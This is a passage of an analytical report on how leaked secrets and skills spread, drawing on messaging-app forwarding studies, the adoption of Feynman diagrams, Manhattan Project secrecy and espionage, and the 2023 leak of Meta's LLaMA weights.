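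Raising 2.85 to the power of 4.5 gives about 111 groups in the last step, while raising 3.68 to the power of 4.86 gives about 560, five times as many. If the chains were equally long, the difference in branching alone would make the last step about three times as large. This suggests that cutting onward sharing by less than a quarter would shrink the last step of a chain by about two thirds.

The comparison overstates how much further the harmful messages spread, however, because the researchers picked them from messages that people had already forwarded many times and compared them with everything else. Harmless messages that had been forwarded as often reached more than half as many people as the harmful ones. The study also leaves out messages that appeared in only one of the sampled groups, so its branching figures describe only chains that spread between groups and can't be used to estimate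 R for all messages. Every message dates from after the limits came in, so the study can't show what the limits changed. The later studies by Melo and colleagues have the same gap, so the estimates of delay depend on simulation.

### Hubs

Melo compared Brazil, India and Indonesia and found that forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 gave clearly different results only in India. Hardly anyone in the Brazilian and Indonesian data belonged to more than 20 groups, and few belonged to more than five, so the limits rarely blocked any forwarding. In India, some users belonged to more than 300 groups. A forwarding limit therefore mainly restricts people who belong to many groups and leaves most others free to share as before.

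This can still lower R greatly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 95 of every 100 users belong to two groups each, and the other five, the hubs, belong to 100 each. The hubs hold 500 of the 690 memberships, so they make up 72 per cent of the people who receive a message sent to a group. If everyone forwards it to as many groups as they can, the average recipient sends it to 73 groups with no limit, 15 with a limit of 20, and 4.2 with a limit of five. The limit of five cuts the average by 94 per cent but restricts only the hubs. A limit of one would restrict everybody, and when Melo tried it, the spread slowed substantially in all three countries.

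A message may seem to be barely spreading until it reaches someone with many contacts. Dan (2018), in *Diffusion of Confidential Information on Networks*, simulated a secret spreading among 100 people, most of whom had one contact, while one had 21. The number who knew the secret rose slowly for a long time and then jumped, apparently when the best-connected person learned it.

Limits on forwarding fail when groups are so large that a single share reaches thousands of people. Melo ran the same simulation on groups from Telegram, a rival app, and found that the limit made no significant difference. One Telegram group in the data had almost 100,000 members, so sharing a message there was close to posting it publicly.

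Some organisations design their networks to have few links between parts. Huberman and Adamic, in *Information Dynamics in the Networked World*, describe an analysis of the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members in one part of the network didn't know those in another, so the discovery of one cell would have left the rest nearly intact. But messages had to take unusually long routes, and the analyst concluded that the group had given up efficiency for secrecy. A laboratory that separates its teams to contain a leak similarly slows its own work.

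### When sharing falls off with distance

In a network with strong hubs, a message can spread widely even if each person is very unlikely to pass it on. But most messages don't spread widely. *Information Flow in Social Groups* (Wu, Huberman and colleagues, 2003) suggests that this is because people pass information to those they think will be interested, and interest declines with social distance.

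The researchers started with the mailboxes of 40 volunteers, 30 of them at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. Of the attachments forwarded at least once, only 5 per cent had reached more than one volunteer, and for web links the figure was 10 per cent. A sample of 40 mailboxes misses most of the copies that went elsewhere, so this is weak evidence of the true size of each chain.

The simulation that followed used a real one-week email log with 120,000 entries and more than 7,000 recipients. A random sender received an item, and for the next 24 hours every email from that sender had a probability p of passing it on. The same rule applied to each new holder. An outbreak counted as large if the item spread to more than 30 people. When p was the same for every email, the threshold for large outbreaks was below 0.01.

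They then multiplied p by the distance between sender and recipient in the organisation, raised to the power of −1.75. Immediate colleagues were at distance 1 and anyone outside HP Labs was at distance 8, so an email to an outsider was about 3 per cent as likely to carry the item as an email to an immediate colleague. The threshold rose from below 0.01 to 0.20. Large outbreaks stayed at about 50 people even when p was 1, so that every email to an immediate colleague passed the item on.

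The exact numbers depend on that power of −1.75, which the researchers took from how similarity between Stanford students' home pages fell as the number of links between them grew. Nobody measured how fast sharing falls off inside the company. But the size of the change suggests that a guard might gain more from making people reluctant to share across departments than from asking everyone to be discreet. Wu and colleagues also concluded that finding hubs is not enough to make a message reach most of a community. Of the hundreds of people a hub writes to, only a few may care about a particular item.

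### Limited attention

Lerman (2016), in *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, objects to comparing the spread of information to the spread of disease at all. On Twitter and the news site Digg, information usually failed to spread. The biggest story on Digg, the death of Michael Jackson, drew votes from about 5 per cent of active users, and most stories that made the front page drew votes from less than 0.1 per cent. A standard epidemic model run on the same network of followers predicted far larger outbreaks.

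Lerman's explanation is that people have too much to read. In the standard epidemic model, each infected friend gives a person another independent chance of catching the disease. On Digg, repeated exposure added much less, because people who hadn't responded the first time were unlikely to do so later. When researchers changed the model to allow only one chance of infection, the simulated outbreaks shrank by about a factor of ten and matched the real ones. New posts also push old ones down the screen, and this happens fastest for people who follow many accounts. These users were less likely to share any given item, so they spread less than their number of contacts suggests.

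The objection is strong for public chatter, but its evidence tracks who shared something, not who saw it. Someone who read a link on Twitter and didn't repost it counts as uninfected in these data, though in a leak that person would have the item. Many more people can therefore have a leaked item than small chains of sharing suggest.

### Whether a prized secret would fade too

Limited attention probably protects a secret only while people fail to see its value. A description of the card-cloning method, buried in a long document in a busy chat, might go unnoticed like any other post. A thief who recognised it would save it immediately and might look for more. Lerman also reports that the chance of somebody reposting a link on Twitter depended on how long it had been in that person's feed, not on the link's age. If the same is true of secrets, an old one that reappears where someone recognises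 its value is as dangerous as a new one.

The email study, where interest falls with distance in the organisation, fits a specialised technique better, since few people outside the field would want it. But organisational distance is a poor measure of who would want the technique. Wu and colleagues placed all outsiders at the maximum distance, though the outsider most eager for a laboratory's secret may be a rival doing the same work.

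Trust may limit the spread of a secret even when lack of interest doesn't. People tend to tell secrets to those they know well, so sharing could be frequent inside a group and rare outside it, as in the email study. This limit would be less secure than the cap of 50 people suggests, because someone who takes a job at another firm can bring the secret there in one step. The new colleagues are then at distance 1, and sharing can begin again at the full rate.

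## Feynman diagrams, 1949 to 1959

A hard technique spreads more slowly than a message because most people need a teacher to learn it. The history of Feynman diagrams among physicists after the Second World War shows how much this can slow the spread. Secrecy played no part in the delay, since the main papers were in print from 1949.

Feynman diagrams are line drawings of the ways particles can interact. The American physicist Richard Feynman introduced them in 1948 as an aid to calculation. Each drawing stands for part of a long sum, and the drawings help physicists keep track of the sum's terms, which number about ten in a simple calculation and nearly a thousand in a more exact one.

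### Counting the adopters

Bettencourt and colleagues counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams in the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan, and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union, because the diagrams arrived there later. The researchers went through the journals page by page because citations were an unreliable sign of use. Early authors often cited the papers that introduced the diagrams without using the method, and by the early 1950s many used the diagrams without citing those papers.

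The counts from journals probably understate how many people could use the diagrams at any given date. They leave out anyone who learned the method but didn't publish, and most of the papers came from graduate students who had trained for a few years before publishing.

The researchers fitted three models to these counts. In the simplest, each physicist is susceptible to adopting the diagrams, has adopted them, or has given them up, and new students keep joining the susceptible group. The incubation model adds a class of people who have met the diagrams but can't yet use them. The last model also includes sceptics, who compete with adopters for newcomers. In this model, a sceptic's objections can make a listener curious about the diagrams.

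| Country | Mean R, simplest model | Mean R with incubation | Mean R with incubation and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 7 | 23 | 15 |
| Japan | 17 | 105 | 65 |
| USSR | 6 | 56 | 25 |

Japan has the highest R in every model, but the estimates are very uncertain. For the Soviet Union, all three models are off by about the same amount, 1.4 to 1.5 authors per data point, yet their estimates of R range from 6 to 56. The more complex models fit the American data better, cutting the average error from 2.8 authors to 1.5, though some of that improvement is expected from models with more adjustable numbers. Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the model with sceptics partly because historians know that both apprenticeship and resistance mattered.

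Even that model could not have predicted the outcome from the early data, which it fitted about equally well whether the adopters or the sceptics eventually won. The researchers kept only the fits in which the adopters won, because they knew this had happened.

### A high R and a slow spread

R is high here because people kept using the technique for a long time. In the simplest model, an American adopter surrounded by susceptible colleagues wins over about two people every three years for about nine years, or six or seven in all. At that rate, the number of adopters doubles roughly every 15 months. Early COVID-19 had a lower estimated R, 2.57, but cases doubled in about four days.

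The length of an adopter's career is also the part of the estimate that the data constrain least, because six years of counts can't show how long people will keep using something. The researchers capped career length at 40 years. The incubation model's best fit to the American data reached this cap and gave an R of 38. With a 20-year cap and everything else in the fit unchanged, R would have been 17, but the early doubling time would have risen only from about 22 months to between 23 and 24. Two estimates of R can therefore differ by a factor of two and still describe almost the same spread over the years that matter to someone responding to a leak.

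The rate per year is more useful to someone trying to contain a technique. If every American adopter had stopped teaching the diagrams after one year, R in the simplest model would have fallen to about 0.7, and the spread would have tended to die out. Japanese adopters won people over more than three times as fast, so they would have had to stop within about five months for the same to happen. The calculation assumes that newcomers could learn only from adopters, which became less true once good textbooks appeared. Still, it suggests that when a technique is hard to learn, there is time for restraint to work even after several people have it.

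### Why the Soviet Union was late

The Cold War ended informal communication between American and Soviet physicists months before Feynman and his colleague Freeman Dyson introduced the diagrams. Soviet physicists adopted them later than physicists in the United States and Japan, and more slowly at first. From 1955, American and Soviet physicists began to meet again for extended visits under the "Atoms for Peace" initiatives. According to Bettencourt and colleagues, Soviet adoption reached a rate comparable to that in the other two countries only after these visits.

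Resistance from physicists, as well as lack of contact, slowed the spread of the diagrams. In the early 1950s, Lev Landau refused to allow any discussion of them at his famous Moscow seminar and told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. A seminar like Landau's would normally help spread new techniques, so his refusal probably slowed the diagrams more than an ordinary physicist's indifference would have. Americans resisted too, but with less effect. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, J. Robert Oppenheimer held up Dyson's attempts to win converts for several weeks, until the physicist Hans Bethe intervened. At Harvard, where Julian Schwinger had a rival method, graduate students learned something about the diagrams but used them little in their early work.

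The fitted models can't separate the effects of isolation from those of resistance. In the simplest model, the Soviet Union had about one susceptible physicist in 1952, while the United States had nearly a hundred in 1949. The Soviet figure can't be literally true, because Soviet physics was growing about as fast as American physics. The models have no term for a closed border or a hostile professor, so a physicist held back by either is probably just not counted as susceptible. Once the number of susceptible Soviet physicists grew, the estimated rate at which each Soviet adopter won over others was about twice the American rate.

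The timing is better evidence for the importance of contact, since adoption sped up after the visits resumed. But the mid and late 1950s also brought new textbooks and new uses for the diagrams outside particle physics, which would have helped adoption in any country. The lag of about three years before the Soviet count begins is best attributed to both isolation and resistance, with isolation probably the larger cause.

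The diagrams spread fastest in Japan, although it was poor and had only recently been at war with the United States. Japanese theorists were visiting Princeton from 1948, while Dyson was developing the method. A new national group of particle theorists circulated a newsletter and unpublished papers, and a tenfold expansion of the university system moved young physicists to new posts around the country. Japanese physicists also had less to learn, because researchers in Japan had already developed similar methods. Contact like the visits and the newsletter, which Soviet physicists lacked, may therefore not be the only reason the diagrams spread faster in Japan than in the Soviet Union.

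### Tacit knowledge

Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case across all three countries in which a few physicists learned the diagrams well enough to use them from articles or textbooks alone. Almost everyone else had repeated contact with other users before publishing work that used the diagrams. In *Spreading the tools of theory*, Kaiser, Ito and Hall conclude from the same history that skills in theoretical science pass from person to person much as laboratory skills do, even though theoretical work needs only pen and paper.

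The missing knowledge is tacit. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could. A physicist might follow every line of a paper on the diagrams and still not know which ones to draw for a new problem, or how to tell that one is missing.

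The model with sceptics gives a rough estimate of how much contact with users sped up adoption. An American who had come across the diagrams but had no further contact with users would have taken nearly five years to start using them. If one colleague in ten was already a user, the wait would have fallen to about nine months. The fitted values were almost at the edge of the ranges that the researchers allowed, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

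The evidence that papers alone were not enough to spread the diagrams has a weakness. Nearly all physicists work among other physicists, so most adopters would have met a user beforehand even if the papers had been enough. The Soviet case helps address this, because adoption lagged there when personal contact broke off, even though publication continued. Age also mattered, as more than 80 per cent of the early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, while older physicists mostly kept to the methods they had. A leaked technique of this kind would probably spread first among people still in training.

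Such a technique can become widely available years after it is posted publicly. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them.

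One of their reasons is that the first designers badly misjudged the work. They recount in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, not turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

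That history doesn't show how much work a good document would save a second group, because Los Alamos had no earlier design to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi also rely partly on the recollections of weapons designers, who may overrate the part of the job that only they can do. The Soviet bomb programme is a more direct test because it had stolen American designs to work from.

### Whether an AI assistant can replace the teacher

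Someone with a leaked document can now ask an AI model about it at any hour, which a physicist reading a paper in Moscow in 1952 could not do. If the answers are good enough, the delay of years between reading about a technique and using it may shrink. Test scores suggest they might be. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

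The largest test in a real laboratory gave a less impressive result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks relevant to biosecurity. The only human instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

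So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 2.6 times.

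Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey manual skill better than text does. More than half of the internet group also mastered one basic technique that people traditionally learn from a mentor, though the researchers had expected it to be much harder. Video may therefore be enough to teach some of what counts as tacit knowledge. But the trial had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how far either video or AI falls short of one.

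In November 2026 a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged the idea that poor manual skill explained most of the failures. They read the participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on one task that began with a planning step on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that step had chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the practical work from about 21 per cent to 41 per cent. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general do practical work, since the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands.

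The AI models in the trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show a larger benefit, but a laboratory would have to run it to find out. For a guard, the 2025 result is a poor basis for assuming that a difficult technique will stay difficult.

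AI helps beginners much more when the whole job can be done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools, randomly giving some of them access to AI. AI raised the apprentices' productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks chosen to be beyond their training. Difficulty would therefore probably do less to slow the spread of a leaked technique for writing software than of one that needs a laboratory.

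It is less clear whether people learn the technique or only get the job done. Brosch and colleagues found no loss in the apprentices' immediate understanding of the tasks. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers in which AI lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. In the 1950s people had to understand the diagrams to use or teach them, but someone with an AI assistant may be able to use a technique without understanding it, and pass the document on to someone else who has the same assistant.

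## The secret of the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later. In between, few people outside the American and British projects obtained the secret designs, and hardly any of those who did could have built anything from them. The Soviet state could, which made it far more important than the average recipient, so keeping the number of holders small gave little protection.

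### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard persuaded the British government to keep a patent on the idea secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought that the reaction wouldn't work and that secrecy was foreign to science.

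In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons can split uranium atoms. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms. Only two groups were running experiments that could show whether it did, one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

Fermi first answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's paper. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival American group agreed to the plan, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

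Joliot's group refused to join the pact. Szilard had written to them in February promising a cable, but it never came, and they had already published one result. According to Weart, they couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact pushed by two refugees, and they feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it. A mistaken news release had also convinced them that an American team had already published. Since Joliot's group was determined to publish, the others could achieve little by withholding their results, and the Columbia group released its papers too.

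The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April 1939. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success", but the secret might not have lasted long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that once Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer knew about fission, they all thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another. Other laboratories would probably have measured the neutrons before long.

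Szilard then tried to stop the publication of individual papers. In 1940 Fermi and a student found from a measurement that carbon was suitable for a reactor, and Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result. An administrator at Columbia took Szilard's side, and the result stayed secret. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and committed to a much rarer material that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

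Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that rivals will notice it, though. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Ord reports that Soviet scientists found the article only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. But the Germans would have had more reason to notice Fermi's figure, since they were trying to measure the same thing.

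The Berkeley article drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date, so they could now delay publication without losing credit. But Ord writes that the Soviets inferred that an American bomb project existed when prominent names disappeared from the journals.

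### Compartmentalisation

The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The project's main protection was compartmentalisation, dividing a secret so that few people hold more than a fragment. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* gives the two rules behind it, which together form the need-to-know principle. Employees had to need a piece of information to do their jobs, and they could have only as much of it as the job required. The Army split up blueprints, divided orders for raw materials among suppliers, and told most workers nothing about what their plant made.

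Under the policy, fewer people knew each part of the secret, and each of them had less to pass on. Suppose that a secret has five parts and that 30 people each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet. If everybody knows everything, the whole secret has a 79 per cent chance of getting out. If six people know each part, the chance that someone talks is still 79 per cent, but the chance that all five parts reach the same outsider is at most about one in 770. Adding one equally reliable director who knows all five parts raises the chance of the whole secret getting out to about 5 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the director.

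Many people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had to see a large part of the project. In 1943 its director, Oppenheimer, wrote rules that Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes as a middle ground between the free exchange that scientists wanted and Groves's compartmentalization. Sharing more information helped the work, but it also let a spy there learn far more than one in a factory could.

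Scientists complained that compartmentalisation slowed their work. Szilard told Congress after the war that without it the country could have had the bomb 18 months earlier. Under it, he said, nobody had "put two and two together" about uranium. But Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and bad management seems to explain part of the delay. According to Ord, the official in charge of the early American programme filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to the scientists. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the secrecy. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said that it had wasted talent and time. Groves, however, believed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

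Security officers stopped some leaks. They found Soviet contacts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and the laboratories dismissed the suspects. The Army drafted some of them into posts where they could do no harm. One of them, a reserve officer, had taken highly classified papers to a posting in northern Canada, where officers confiscated them from his baggage. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that phone-tapping and mail-reading caught no spies at Los Alamos.

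### The spies and their one customer

Soviet intelligence had a summary of Britain's research on the bomb by September 1941. Later the best material came from spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, arrived in 1944 with the British team. The British had vouched for him and barred the Americans from checking his background. Ted Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviets. David Greenglass, a machinist, was open with his bunkmates about being a communist. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019), and there may have been others.

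To leak the secret, a scientist handed papers to a courier such as Harry Gold, who passed them to Soviet officers working under diplomatic cover. The officers sent them to Moscow. Each holder passed the material to about one other, so R was close to one, a rate at which most leaks die out. Gold could do nothing with the designs himself. In Moscow, only Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, saw all of the material (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*). A count of holders would have shown that the leak was barely spreading, even though it had already reached the government most able to use it.

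Slowing the later links of the chain does little against this kind of recipient. As with public posting, the danger depends on how many people hold the secret, for how long, and how likely each is to approach the recipient. Ord estimates that key ideas reached the Soviets between two months and two years after the breakthroughs. Stopping some of the spies might still have helped. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviets received the plutonium bomb design from two sources, which reassured them that it was not an American trick. That reassurance mattered because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

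### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalls that officials responsible for secrecy wanted a report as much as those who favoured openness did. So many people had worked on the bomb that some disclosure was inevitable, and an official account would set a limit on what anyone else could reveal.

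Quist's *Security Classification of Information* reproduces the rules for what the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, could include. Each item had to be something scientists already knew or could guess. It also had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something that a group of 15 in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover within a year. This last test assumes that secrecy gains at most the time others would need to make the discovery themselves. The weakness of the rules was that they judged items one at a time, while a reader who received them all together learned which problems the Americans had thought worth solving and that those problems had solutions.

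Princeton University Press's edition of the report, 60,000 copies, sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. Gordin (2010), a historian at Princeton, says the Soviets translated the report and distributed it very widely, but showed the spies' material only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, who first had to sign a promise not to spread it. Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets because they already knew much of it. Both may be right, since Kurchatov could have learned little from the report while thousands of engineers without access to the intelligence learned a great deal.

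The first published version of the report mentioned a reactor problem that the censors had meant to leave out. They removed the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and, Ord writes, learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying brought the test forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, favours two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, when they would otherwise have learned of it from the Americans' announcements in August 1945.

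Two years is probably near the top of the plausible range. Ord puts the Soviet programme of 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and Gordin says it began in earnest in 1945, so for much of those 29 months hardly anyone was available to act on the information. Gordin also thinks uranium was the real bottleneck. During the war Groves had quietly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known deposits. Soviet troops found some uranium in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov said it allowed the first Soviet plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier. If so, that uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

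Wellerstein doubts that anyone can say how much time spying saved the Soviets, because they repeated all the work themselves to check it. They also had to work out on their own most of how to produce the fuel, which was most of the labour. As a rough comparison, he notes that the Soviets took 19 months to get from their first experimental reactor to a full-sized one, only three fewer than the Americans. The Soviet count starts in December 1946, so it leaves out any time the spies had saved before then.

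Materials and information are hard to separate here. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the spies weakened the uranium blockade, because the plutonium route let the Soviets use their low-quality ore more cheaply and quickly than a uranium bomb would have. Espionage probably saved the Soviets about a year, with their pace depending mostly on industry and ore.

### Details or the general outline

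After the war, Groves kept the most advanced technical details secret but released the general outline. His critics thought the outline would save a rival more time than the details would. Szilard said the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road" that other nations would have to take.

Groves had a reasonable case for secrecy. According to Wellerstein, generals like him thought that a rival would have to reinvent many industrial tricks at great expense, and that written details would shorten the work. They did not expect to deny anyone the bomb forever, but secrecy could delay a rival, much as tacit knowledge delayed the spread of Feynman diagrams.

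Gordin nevertheless judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong". The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and could order factories built, so it could work out many details once it knew which route led to a bomb. In Gordin's account, the most important thing the spies supplied was the fairly general fact that the simpler American design would not work with plutonium. Smyth thought that published and stolen information both mattered less than the certainty that a bomb was possible, which everyone had after Hiroshima. A country with weaker industry might have needed the details much more, so Groves's policy was probably better suited to slowing such countries than the Soviet Union.

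Neither side could protect the secret indefinitely. In November 1945, a committee of leading project scientists told Groves that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but they expected such control to weaken American science "disastrously" over perhaps twenty years.

### What the United States did with four years

Nobody knew at the time that the American monopoly would last four years. Gordin reports that predictions ranged from two years to forever. Groves settled on 20 years, partly because of the uranium purchases, which were secret and so could not be cited in public debate. According to Houghton's doctoral dissertation, the consensus in Washington was that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The United States was also poorly equipped to improve these guesses. President Truman had abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September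 1945, and the Central Intelligence Agency was not created until September 1947.

The government did finish some tasks it could do alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and created a legal category, "restricted data", for information about making weapons, nuclear fuel and atomic power. The act was the first American statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Smyth believed Congress could hardly have debated the act so openly without the published report. The military also learned to detect distant nuclear explosions. An American weather plane picked up traces of the Soviet test five days after it happened, and Truman announced the test before Moscow had said anything.

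International control needed Soviet consent. Bohr had argued in 1944 that only openness between nations could prevent an arms race, but he failed to persuade Roosevelt or Churchill. An American plan of 1946 would have controlled uranium and other materials rather than secrets, and Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under his version, an international authority would run the dangerous parts of the industry and carry out inspections, and no country could veto punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the plan at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

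That vote came 32 months before the Soviet test. The negotiators still had time but could not agree, and another year of American monopoly would probably not have changed the result. Under the plan, Stalin would have had to accept inspection and not build a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The 1946 Act added to the deadlock by barring exchanges of information with other countries on industrial atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

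Some of the measures that bought time may also have made agreement harder. Soviet spies reported in 1945 that the Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium. Ord notes that the reports showed Moscow its wartime allies were already working against it.

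## The leak of Meta's LLaMA model weights, 2023

Facebook's parent company, Meta, limited who could have the weights of its language model LLaMA, but the limits lasted only about a week. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights online, where anyone could copy them, whereas the American bomb designs had reached one government through a few private individuals.

### From approved researchers to everyone

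Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case, according to CyberScoop. On Friday 3 March, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the weights. Someone also asked Meta, on the company's page for the project, to add the link. People who download a torrent also upload pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

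The weights could have leaked this early even if the researchers were careful. If each holder had a one in a thousand chance of posting them in any given week, as in the card example, then with about 700 approved researchers there would have been about a 50% chance of a leak in the first week.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to remove copies of the weights, and it did. Two weeks later Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that downloaded the weights. GitHub took the script down the next day, but neither removal affected the torrent.

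On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that people could use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. Meta seemed to have done minimal vetting, according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The weights had been public for three months by then, so the senators could influence only later releases.

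Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most companies to use them commercially. It did the same in July 2024 with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Meta has since partly moved away from releasing weights. Epoch AI, a research group, lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available through Meta's servers, not as a download.

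Other leaks and thefts followed. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The model was a compressed copy of an old one, so the loss was limited. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. A thief would still need engineers and factories to build anything from those files. In July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker using an AI agent had breached it, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. Developers store private models there as well as public ones, so a break-in could expose many owners' files at once.

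### Why a file spreads differently

A copy of the smallest LLaMA model takes about 20 minutes to download on an ordinary home connection and works exactly as well as the original. gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows that by 4 March, the day after the posting, one user had already loaded this model and was testing it with prompts. Feynman diagrams spread more slowly because physicists usually needed repeated contact with someone who already used them before they could apply them, and the number of American adopters took about 15 months to double.

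Nobody had to teach that user how LLaMA worked. Setting the model up took some skill, but one programmer could write instructions or software that made it easier for everybody else. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published a free program that ran LLaMA on a laptop.

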